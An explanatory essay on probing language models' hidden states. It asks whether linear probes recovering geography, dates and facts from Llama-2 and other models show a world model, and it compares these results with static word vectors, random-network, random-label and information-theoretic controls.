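In one of the best-known studies of what newer models represent, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. The probes recovered the coordinates of places around the world and the years in which historical figures died. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as evidence that Llama-2 learns more than superficial statistics and has the basic ingredients of a *world model*, a compact internal model of whatever the text describes.

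Static embeddings are a natural control for this claim because they contain only statistics about which words occur together. If a probe can recover much the same map from them, finding the map in Llama-2 does not show that the model has learned more than those statistics.

### Reading coordinates from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark's largest dataset has 39,585 places, each with a Wikipedia page viewed at least 5,000 times over three years. Another has 37,539 people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model, recorded the hidden state at its last token and trained a ridge regression to predict the place's coordinates or the person's year of death, such as 1321 for Dante.

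Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Let A be a matrix with one hidden state per row, and Y the matrix of true coordinates or years. The probe's weights W are the ones that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error on the training names. The second is a penalty that makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training set, and the constant λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the probe could easily fit these patterns because each hidden state has thousands of numbers.

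The score is R², computed on names that the probe was not trained on:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. A probe that does worse than predicting the mean has a negative score.

| Target | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, world | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
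| Coordinates, United States | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Coordinates, New York City | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Year of death | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Small neural networks did hardly better as probes than linear ones, so the information seems to be available in linear form. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before it lowered the scores.

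### Earlier maps from text

Researchers had made maps from word statistics long before this. *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) measured how similar the contexts of 50 large American cities' names were in newspaper text, then arranged the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. The method used no coordinates, yet one axis of the plane correlated with longitude (0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper) and the other with latitude (0.32 to 0.44). When 28 students marked the same cities on a blank sheet, the correlations averaged 0.81 and 0.83. The newspaper maps were crude, but they support the hypothesis that "cities that are located together are debated together".

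Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, came closer to the later experiment. They trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from BERT, two other language models of the time and Word2Vec, a set of static vectors. They measured the percentage by which each probe reduced error compared with one trained on shuffled coordinates. Linear probes reduced error by 50% for Word2Vec, 45% for the smaller BERT, 56% for BERT-large and 36% for GPT-2. When the probe was a small neural network, Word2Vec had the largest reduction, 67%. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, small enough to get the continent roughly right.

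Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this result and suggested that the models had been too small, since the largest had 345 million parameters and Llama-2-70B has about 200 times as many. That is a reasonable explanation for why the language models did poorly, but it doesn't establish how well static vectors would do on the larger set of places, because Gurnee and Tegmark did not test them there.

### The same names with static vectors

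Elan Barenholtz ran that test in *World Properties without World Models*, along with similar tests on claims about pain and emotion. He kept the ridge regression and the original split between training and test names, but replaced each hidden state with the average of the static vectors for the words in the name. He used three sets of vectors, each with 300 numbers per word.

| Representation | Coordinates, world | Year of death |
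|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Static vectors therefore explain about half of the variance, even though no network processes the name. Llama-2 does much better, so the question is what accounts for the difference.

Barenholtz looked for clues a probe could be using by finding words whose vectors are closer to those of place names further east, west, north or south. Eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "learnt", and western ones to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. Southern places are closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". The correlation between this closeness and latitude or longitude reaches 0.45 for some words. None of these words gives a location, but a probe can combine many such clues.

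Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why this works. Let P(i, j) be how often words i and j occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) how often each occurs at all. Static embeddings compress a table whose entries are approximately

M(i, j) ≈ log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

Suppose that for place names M(i, j) depends only on the distance between the two places. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for regularly spaced points, the main components of the vectors then vary across the map like waves, starting with the longest. A linear probe can combine these waves to approximate a coordinate, much as a Fourier series approximates a straight line with sines. With r components and D dimensions, the squared error shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D). Halving it takes about twice as many components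 for years (D = 1) and four times as many for places (D = 2).

Real text fits the theory fairly well. Karkada and colleagues found similar slow waves across the American states in vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The vectors for the months formed a circle in the right order even when they removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, because words like "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season.

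This result makes the distinction between superficial statistics and a world model look less clear. Word statistics can produce a geometry in which neighbouring states have neighbouring vectors, not just a set of labels. Llama-2 might therefore contain a real map that comes from word statistics. But the theory covers frequent words, such as years and states, and most of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's data are much rarer.

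### How sorting by country produces a high R²

A probe can also score well even if the model contains no map, as Gurnee and Tegmark recognised. Suppose the hidden states only indicate which country a place is in. The probe can learn the coordinates of each country's centre and assign them to every place in that country. The map is then in the probe, which learned it from the true coordinates in its training data.

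Six towns show how high such a probe can score. Three are in Kenya and three in Norway, with latitudes rounded to whole degrees.

| Town | True latitude | Predicting the country's mean | Reversing the order in each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mombasa | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Kisumu | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mandera | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Stavanger | 59 | 63 | 67 |
| Trondheim | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Bodø | 67 | 63 | 59 |
| **R²** | | **0.99** | **0.96** |

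The mean latitude is 31.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 6,017.5. When each town is predicted to lie at its country's mean latitude, the squared errors add up to 64, so R² is 1 − 64/6,017.5, or 0.99. The predictions in the last column reverse the north-south order of the towns in each country, putting Bodø in the south of Norway and Stavanger in the north, yet R² is still 0.96. Kenya and Norway differ so much in latitude that the order of the towns within each country hardly affects the score.

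The same is true of the real data. Barenholtz calculated that predicting the mean coordinates of each place's true country scores 0.96 on latitude and 0.97 on longitude, which is better than Llama-2-70B.

He therefore also measured order within groups by subtracting each country's mean from both the predictions and the true values, then correlating what was left. The country-mean predictor scores 0 on this measure, and a perfect map would score 1.

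| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Order within continents, latitude | Order within countries, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| True country only | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.92 | 0 / 0 |

Llama-2-7B orders places within countries better than GloVe does, but not well. When Barenholtz discarded that order by replacing each of the model's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. He concludes that the language models' advantage comes mostly from putting places in the right country, which richer word associations would also improve.

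This conclusion fits the world probe, but the 0.35 understates what the hidden states contain. The probe's weights minimise the total squared error, nearly all of which lies between countries, so training does little to make the probe order places correctly within a country. Barenholtz's own follow-up shows this. He removed from Llama-2-7B's hidden states everything that a linear model could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on the rest. R² fell to about zero, as expected, but the score for order within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what averaged static word vectors could predict beyond the country, these scores fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Much of the information about position within countries is therefore not linearly predictable from those vectors.

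Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset of American places supports the same conclusion. All the places are in one country, yet a probe on Llama-2-7B still reaches an R² of 0.80. However, telling states apart could account for much of that score, and Barenholtz did not test static vectors on these places.

The distinction between coarse sorting and fine order matters less for historical figures. Their death years span nearly 2,800 years, so predicting only the right century gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding, and any gain in R² has to come from better sorting into centuries. No representation scores above 0.14 for ordering people within a century. Placing everyone in the right century would still give a useful timeline, but Llama-2-7B falls short of that, with a median error of 95 years, compared with 175 for GloVe.

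### Vectors for entities instead of words

An average of word vectors cannot single out one person, as the example of Steve Jobs showed. Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec to separate this problem from the limits of word association. It has a static vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word, so a person with an article has their own vector. Training fits an article's vector to predict both the words around links to the article and the other articles it shares links with. The comparison covers only the 89% of places and 63% of figures that have article vectors.

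| Representation | R² on places, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R² on year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

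Giving each entity its own vector closes most of the gap in R². On year of death, their difference from Llama-2-7B is too small to be reliable. On coordinates, the entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B but score 0.11 lower than Llama-2-7B.

Measured by median error, the entity vectors are much worse than either language model at locating places. Pythia has the same R² as the entity vectors on places, but its median error is less than half theirs, and Llama-2-7B's is less than a third. R² squares the errors, so a few misses by thousands of kilometres can cancel the benefit of many accurate predictions. Presumably, Pythia places most names fairly well and a minority very badly, while the entity vectors are moderately wrong about almost all of them.

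Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison also favours the entity vectors in two ways. Each vector is already tied to a specific entity, whereas a language model must resolve the name to a particular place or person. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, which is the source of the place names. The language models have thousands of numbers per name to the vectors' 300, but this makes little difference, since compressing Llama-2-7B's representations to 300 numbers lowers its score by no more than 0.02 on any target.

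Barenholtz takes the entity vectors to show that fixed associations are enough to produce most of the probe's performance. This counts against inferring a world model from the probe's accuracy, but, like the fastText result on LAMA, it doesn't show that Llama-2 lacks stored facts.

### Leaving out countries, continents and centuries

Test names chosen at random come from the same countries as the training names, so a probe that has learned where each country lies will do well on them. Leaving whole countries out of the training set prevents this. If the model encodes a map, a probe trained on other countries should still put the missing country in roughly the right place.

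Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured *proximity error*, the share of all predictions that land closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place does. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-7B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.17 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and the probe has memorised how to convert them into coordinates, but conceded that broader categories could produce the same result. For example, a probe trained without any Portuguese places could still place Porto near Spain if the hidden states mark both as Iberian.

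Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving out each of five continents in turn. For the historical figures, he divided the death years into five periods of equal size and left out one at a time. The scores combine the predictions for all the missing groups:

| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
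| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |

Every representation predicts coordinates less accurately than the mean does. The Llama-2-7B probe trained without data from the Americas has a median longitude error of more than 150 degrees for places there.

This failure counts against a map that a linear probe can extend to new regions, but the test is severe. Almost nothing in the other four continents is as far west as the Americas, so the probe has to extrapolate far beyond its training data. Using longitude as the target adds to the problem. In *muddles about models*, a reply to Gurnee and Tegmark, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a correlation with geography is not a world model. He also passes on Davis's objection that longitude in this analysis runs in a line from −180 to 180 degrees, with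 nothing to show that the ends meet. That is a fair criticism of the extracted map, but the line comes from the probe's target, whatever shape the model's own representation has. Predicting positions on a sphere would be a better test.

The historical periods provide a fairer one, because the three middle periods have training data on both sides.

| Missing period | GloVe, median error | Llama-2-7B, median error |
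|---|---|---|
| 1151–1385 | 174 years | 133 years |
| 1386–1599 | 156 years | 108 years |
| 1600–1814 | 183 years | 97 years |

Llama-2-7B is clearly better here, which is some evidence for a timeline that does not come from the probe's training labels, though not a precise timeline. Each period lasts a little over two centuries, so someone who knew only that a person died in the missing period could guess its midpoint and typically be wrong by 50 to 60 years.

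### Larger models

Llama-2-7B is the largest model in Barenholtz's comparison, and a stronger model might have a better map. Gurnee and Tegmark's results give a first indication, since they also left out countries when probing Llama-2-70B. Its proximity error on the missing countries was 0.164, hardly better than Llama-2-7B's 0.170. The improvement was larger within New York City, where the error for missing boroughs fell from 0.47 to 0.43, but that is still close to random guessing.

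Researchers still interpret newer models in a similar way. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) took text embeddings from commercial models and defined a time axis by subtracting the vectors of late texts from those of early ones. Presidential speeches and other texts fell along the axis in fairly accurate chronological order, which they present as evidence that the embeddings encode time. As a control, they built axes from randomly chosen texts. This helps rule out chance, but the order could still come from vocabulary, since speeches from the same years share topics and names. Averaged word vectors might therefore put them in order too.

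Testing a model's answers directly avoids the problem of a probe that learns the map itself. *GPSBench* (2026) gave coordinates to 14 language models and asked for the place. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 96.5% of the time, the right province 72.9% and the right city 23.0%. GPT-5.1 scored 81.1%, 61.2% and 12.9%. Cities are harder partly because there are so many of them, but the pattern resembles the one in the hidden states. Both models were good at identifying large regions, including provinces as well as countries, and much less precise within them. Small random shifts in the coordinates changed accuracy little, so the models were not simply matching memorised strings of digits.

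Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, separated recall from generalisation at a much finer scale. They fine-tuned three recent open models, of 9 to 20 billion parameters, to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from Airbnb listings, leaving out whole parts of each city. Models given the coordinates as text were best at recalling descriptions from the training data. In the left-out areas, models did better when given each location as a continuous vector, so that nearby points had similar inputs. A model can therefore learn many facts about places without organising them in a way that generalises to places missing from its training data. However, the models learned these facts in fine-tuning, and they might organise facts learned in pre-training differently.

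### Changing the map inside the model

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the map the probe finds. Researchers can test for use by altering a language model's hidden states and seeing how its behaviour changes, but static vectors don't allow this test because they have no behaviour. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama-2-7B that track time or location. When they fixed one time neuron at different values, the model changed the decade it gave for famous songs, films and books. Switching off one of the location neurons hurt the model's predictions most in passages about Europe. In five of the ten worst cases, the word to be predicted was "Europe", as one might expect from a neuron that marks a region.

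Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, altered the spatial representations in two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and concluded that both use an internal model of space. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the main test. The researchers pushed the hidden state for a city such as Tokyo away from the position that matched its true coordinates, and the model became worse at completing "Tokyo is located in the country of". This is evidence that the model uses its spatial representations, which Barenholtz's comparison cannot confirm or refute. But the correct completion is a country, so damage to a simple country label would have the same effect. Asking which of two cities in the same country lies further north would better test whether the model uses a map.

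## Random networks and random labels as controls for hidden-state probes

Static vectors show how much of a probe's score could come from word statistics, but not how much comes from the probe's own training on thousands of labelled examples. To check this, researchers train the same probe on hidden states from an untrained network with random weights, or on randomly assigned labels.

### Why a probe can succeed on an untrained network

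A BERT model with random weights still preserves information about the names it is given. It assigns each token a random but fixed vector, and each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so the vector for "Rossi" leaves a trace in the hidden states of everyone called Rossi. If the probe's training data includes enough of these people, the probe can learn to associate the trace with Italian cities, much as Naive Bayes did by counting words. The probe learns this association from its labels, because the network supplies only the words in the name.

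In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to label words by part of speech, such as noun or verb. A probe on the first layer of ELMo labelled 97.2% of words correctly, and a probe on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors still labelled 96.3% correctly. They point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from hidden states that preserve the whole input.

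### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang's own control keeps the trained network and replaces the labels. For each word v in the vocabulary, they draw a label C(v) at random, and every occurrence of v then has that label, whatever the sentence. They reason that pre-training cannot have taught the network these labels, so the probe must have memorised them. They call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*:

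selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large neural network is much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe is almost as accurate on the untrained network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity is much lower (20.6 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that probes on the untrained network depend more on recognising individual words.

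The method needs adapting for birthplaces. If each person were assigned a random city, the probe could not predict the cities of people in the test set better than chance, because it would not have seen them in training. Selectivity would then equal accuracy minus chance, and a probe that relied entirely on names would look highly selective. *Refit the Probe* (2026) illustrates this limitation. Its control probes were trained on labels shuffled between whole sequences, and on one task they stayed within 0.2 points of the 50% achievable without reading the hidden states. The real probes scored almost 100%. That rules out a probe that memorises noise, but not one that uses a real regularity in the input.

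A better version of the random-label control gives each surname a random city, so Paolo Rossi in the training set and Maria Rossi in the test set get the same city. This measures how well the probe can memorise arbitrary links between names and cities. But real links are easier to learn, because thousands of Italian surnames go with the same few cities, so a probe that guesses from names could still score better on real birthplaces than on random ones.

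*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that could solve this problem. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B (an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

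The equivalent for birthplaces would be to shuffle cities among people with similar names. Dante might get Rome, and another Italian poet might get Florence. A probe could still learn that Italian names go with Italian cities, but not which Italian was born where. If it did better on the real birthplaces than on the shuffled ones, the difference would have to come from something more specific than the type of name.

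Selectivity also has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt and found that it got 74.5% of random part-of-speech labels right, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real labels. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. A network that keeps different words easy to tell apart can help with any labels that depend on the word. Control tasks nevertheless remain in use, and a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives them their own section.

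### Information that is already in the name

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between what the network encodes and what the probe learns. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information. For a hidden state R and a property T, such as place of birth, this is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the birthplace before seeing the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so a better probe always gives a better estimate of the information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large. They also ask why selectivity should penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves a lot of it.

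Their definition has an awkward consequence, which they prove themselves. Processing can lose information but never add any, and BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence S alone, so

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If no two sentences produce the same hidden states in BERT, one could in principle recover a sentence from its hidden states, so they contain exactly as much information about the probed property as the sentence does.

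If no two people share a name, a person's name determines their birthplace. In this technical sense, the words "Dante Alighieri" already contain all the information about where he was born, and a random network that gives every name a different vector keeps all of it. But a perfect probe that could extract this information would have to contain a list of names and birthplaces. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a network that has stored birthplaces from one that has stored nothing. The two networks differ in how well a probe that has seen some people's birthplaces can predict other people's. Pimentel and colleagues likewise conclude that the field should study *ease of extraction*, though they leave open how to define it.

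They also propose a control that changes the representation instead of the labels. A control function c discards part of the hidden state, and the *gain* is the information lost with it:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Their main control function replaces each hidden state with the fastText vector of the word it belongs to. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. FastText reduced it to 0.39 bits and a multilingual BERT to 0.23, so BERT's gain over fastText was only 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in five of eleven languages. In theory the gain can't be negative, so the other six results reflect the difficulty of training probes on limited data. On grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT did better in all eleven languages, but its gain was at most about 12% of the initial uncertainty.

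For a birthplace probe, the control function c could replace the hidden state with the average static vector of the words in the name. Suppose there are 16 equally common cities, so the initial uncertainty is 4 bits. If the static vectors reduce it to 2.5 bits and the hidden states reduce it to 1.5 bits, the gain is one bit, which means that the hidden states narrow the choice to half as many cities as the static vectors do.

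*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) showed that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representation are equivalent ways of choosing a probe. FastText vectors are not random, so this result does not apply to them.

### How many examples the probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found a way to measure ease of extraction. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels, and she has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first batch without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and batches that end at examples t₁,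 t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing to send, so a probe that learns quickly gives a short description.

Suppose Alice wants to send the birthplaces of 1,000 people, spread over 16 cities. Without a probe, each birthplace takes 4 bits, or 4,000 in all. She sends the first 100 this way, using 400 bits, and then fits a probe to them to help encode the other 900. If a probe on a trained network gives the right city a probability of 1/2 each time, those 900 need one bit each and the total is 1,300. If a probe on a random network gives it only 1/8, they need three bits each and the total is 3,100. Both probes have learned something, but the trained network makes the birthplaces much easier to learn.

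A second version of the method counts the cost of sending the probe directly. It treats the probe's weights as uncertain, with a distribution β that training adjusts and a fixed prior α, and computes

L = KL(β ‖ α) − (average over β of Σ log₂ p(label | hidden state))

The first term measures how far training has moved the weights from the prior, and so how complicated the probe has become. Voita and Titov found that the two versions agree. Applied to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, the first version gives these results:

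| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random labels | Thousands of bits, real / random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones. This is possible because each word has only one random label, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Description length is shorter for the real labels, as expected, and on the first layer it differs fivefold between the two tasks, while accuracy differs by less than six points.

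A short description still doesn't show that the network has stored the birthplaces. A network that groups Norwegian names together would shorten the description too, because the probe could learn about all of them from a few examples.

### A test against a hundred random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem and proposes a significance test.

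The test runs the whole analysis on the trained network and again on B networks with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one on birthplaces, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. We add 1 to both counts to include the trained network, which would be another draw from the same distribution if training had made no difference. If no random network matches it, p is 1/101, or about 0.0099, the lowest value possible with 100 random networks. Lowering that limit to 0.001 would take 999 random networks.

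The paper applied the test to three kinds of probe. The first used 1,000 sentences to predict from BERT's hidden states whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer did far better than random guessing, but none was distinguishable from probes on the random networks. This is probably because words such as "awful" remain recognisable after passing through random layers, and the probe can learn which ones are negative. BERT may still represent something about sentiment, since a test with so few sentences could easily miss a modest advantage, and the later layers did show an upward trend.

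Part-of-speech probes on BERT passed the test only in the middle layers. The third experiment used place names from Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset and Pythia-160m, a small language model. The random networks kept the trained word embeddings but had random layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, a little below its score on GloVe vectors. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so those layers had clearly learned something about where places are. But the random networks differ little from one another, so even a small improvement can be many standard deviations, and the paper calls this one slight.

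Methods that use no labels can also score well on random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into features that people can interpret. The interpretability scores were often similar for trained and random networks, although the random networks' features mostly responded to single tokens.

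### Searching the control as widely as the model

Researchers usually probe every layer and report the best one. If a useless probe has a 5% chance of looking significant at any one layer, and the results at 12 layers are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

A fair control therefore has to include the same search. If a paper reports the best of 12 layers for the trained network, it should also report the best of 12 for each random network, even if the layer differs each time. The same applies to the choice of token, the size of the probe and the penalty on its weights. The salmon test meets this requirement if the researcher includes the choice of layer in the analysis repeated for every random network.

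Small departures from this rule are easy to overlook. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains its control probes with the penalty that worked best for the real probes. A penalty chosen for the shuffled labels might have raised the control's score a little, though probably not enough to close the 0.28 gap between the real and control probes.

### Probing recent models for LAMA's kind of facts

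In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) applied linear probes to the kind of facts that LAMA tests. They theorize that a model can store facts in the geometry of the subject's vector. Dante's vector, for example, would be a sum of parts for Florence, Italian, poet and so on, and a later component would pick out the part needed to answer the question.

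The researchers first trained very small models on 4,096 made-up subjects with random answers, so that no heuristic could help. With enough dimensions, a linear probe fitted on some of the subjects recovered the answers for the others almost perfectly. When the researchers froze the subjects' vectors at random values before training, the same probe's accuracy fell to chance. This is strong evidence that the probe was detecting something the model had learned. But with longer vectors, the models with frozen subject vectors also learned every fact, by storing the facts in their other weights. A probe on the subject's vector can therefore fail completely on a model that has learned all the answers.

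Ravfogel and colleagues probed real models using facts from T-REx, the source of most of LAMA. The probe had to map the hidden state for a name to the model's output vector for the first token of the answer, choosing from the whole vocabulary.

| Model | Probe, best layer | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53% | 18% |

The probes score three to four times the baseline, far too large a gap for the choice of layer to explain. But their scores are highest for the languages a person speaks (85% or 86%) and among the lowest for place of birth (30% for the smaller Llama model and 35% for the larger). Guessing from names could produce this pattern, since a name indicates a person's language more reliably than their city of birth, but so could the much larger number of possible cities.

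The controls on these models were random choice from the vocabulary, the majority baseline, a comparison with layer 0 (the input embeddings) and a split that kept the test subjects out of the probe's training data. None used a random network or random labels. The split prevents the probe from memorising the test subjects, but the probe can still learn from other people with similar names.

Layer 0 is the most informative of these controls because the network has not yet combined the words of a name. On T-REx, the probes found some signal there. On a separate set of facts about people, the mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right answer is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third) was 0.44 at layer 0 and 0.69 at the best layer. Much of the signal is therefore present in the words themselves. The rise in later layers is consistent with the model retrieving facts about the person, but the probe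 could also guess better once the network has combined the first name and surname.

The T-REx test included only facts that the model "knows", meaning that the answer's first token was among its top three predictions. This criterion doesn't exclude guesses. For example, BERT-large's list of Italian cities for the composer Conti would have met it.

### What each control isolates

The controls test different explanations of a probe's success, so passing one says little about the others. For a birthplace probe, they compare as follows:

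| Control | Explanation it tests | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A random city for each surname | The probe can memorise any labels | Names reveal the country |
| Cities shuffled among people with similar names | The type of name is enough | The model links the person to the city for another reason, such as having worked there |
| Layer 0 or static vectors | The separate words of the name are enough | Later layers combine the words into a better guess |
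| Random layers on trained embeddings | Word vectors and the architecture are enough | The trained layers learned to guess from names |
| Fully random network | Recognising the words is enough | Anything learned in pre-training, including which names are Italian |
| Best layer of each random network | The search found a lucky layer | The same as for a single layer |

The random network is the most popular of these controls, and the usual objection, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself raises, is that it is too easy to beat. A model that had learned only that surnames ending in "-sen" are often Norwegian could beat all 100 random networks on birthplaces (p = 0.0099) without having stored anyone's birthplace.

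The paper suggests harder comparisons, such as randomising one block of layers at a time or using a checkpoint from partway through training. An early checkpoint could be particularly useful for probing birthplaces if the model learns what Norwegian names look like before it learns where individual Norwegians were born. But researchers can't be sure in advance that a given checkpoint falls between those two stages. Shuffling cities among people with similar names avoids this problem and needs no second network, but the result depends on how well the researcher groups the names.

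## Truth probes tested on reworded statements

A truth probe is a classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states. Given the hidden state for "Dante was born in Florence" or "Dante was born in Osaka", it estimates the probability that the statement is true, without having to name Dante's birthplace. Beating baselines that use random networks and random labels would show that a truth probe relies on something the model learned in training, but that could be how true statements are usually worded. Researchers check for this by testing the probe on reworded statements or another dataset.

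### Why high accuracy looked like evidence of knowledge

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a truth probe that later studies use for comparison. They assembled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The probe was a small neural network that took the hidden state at the end of each statement as input.

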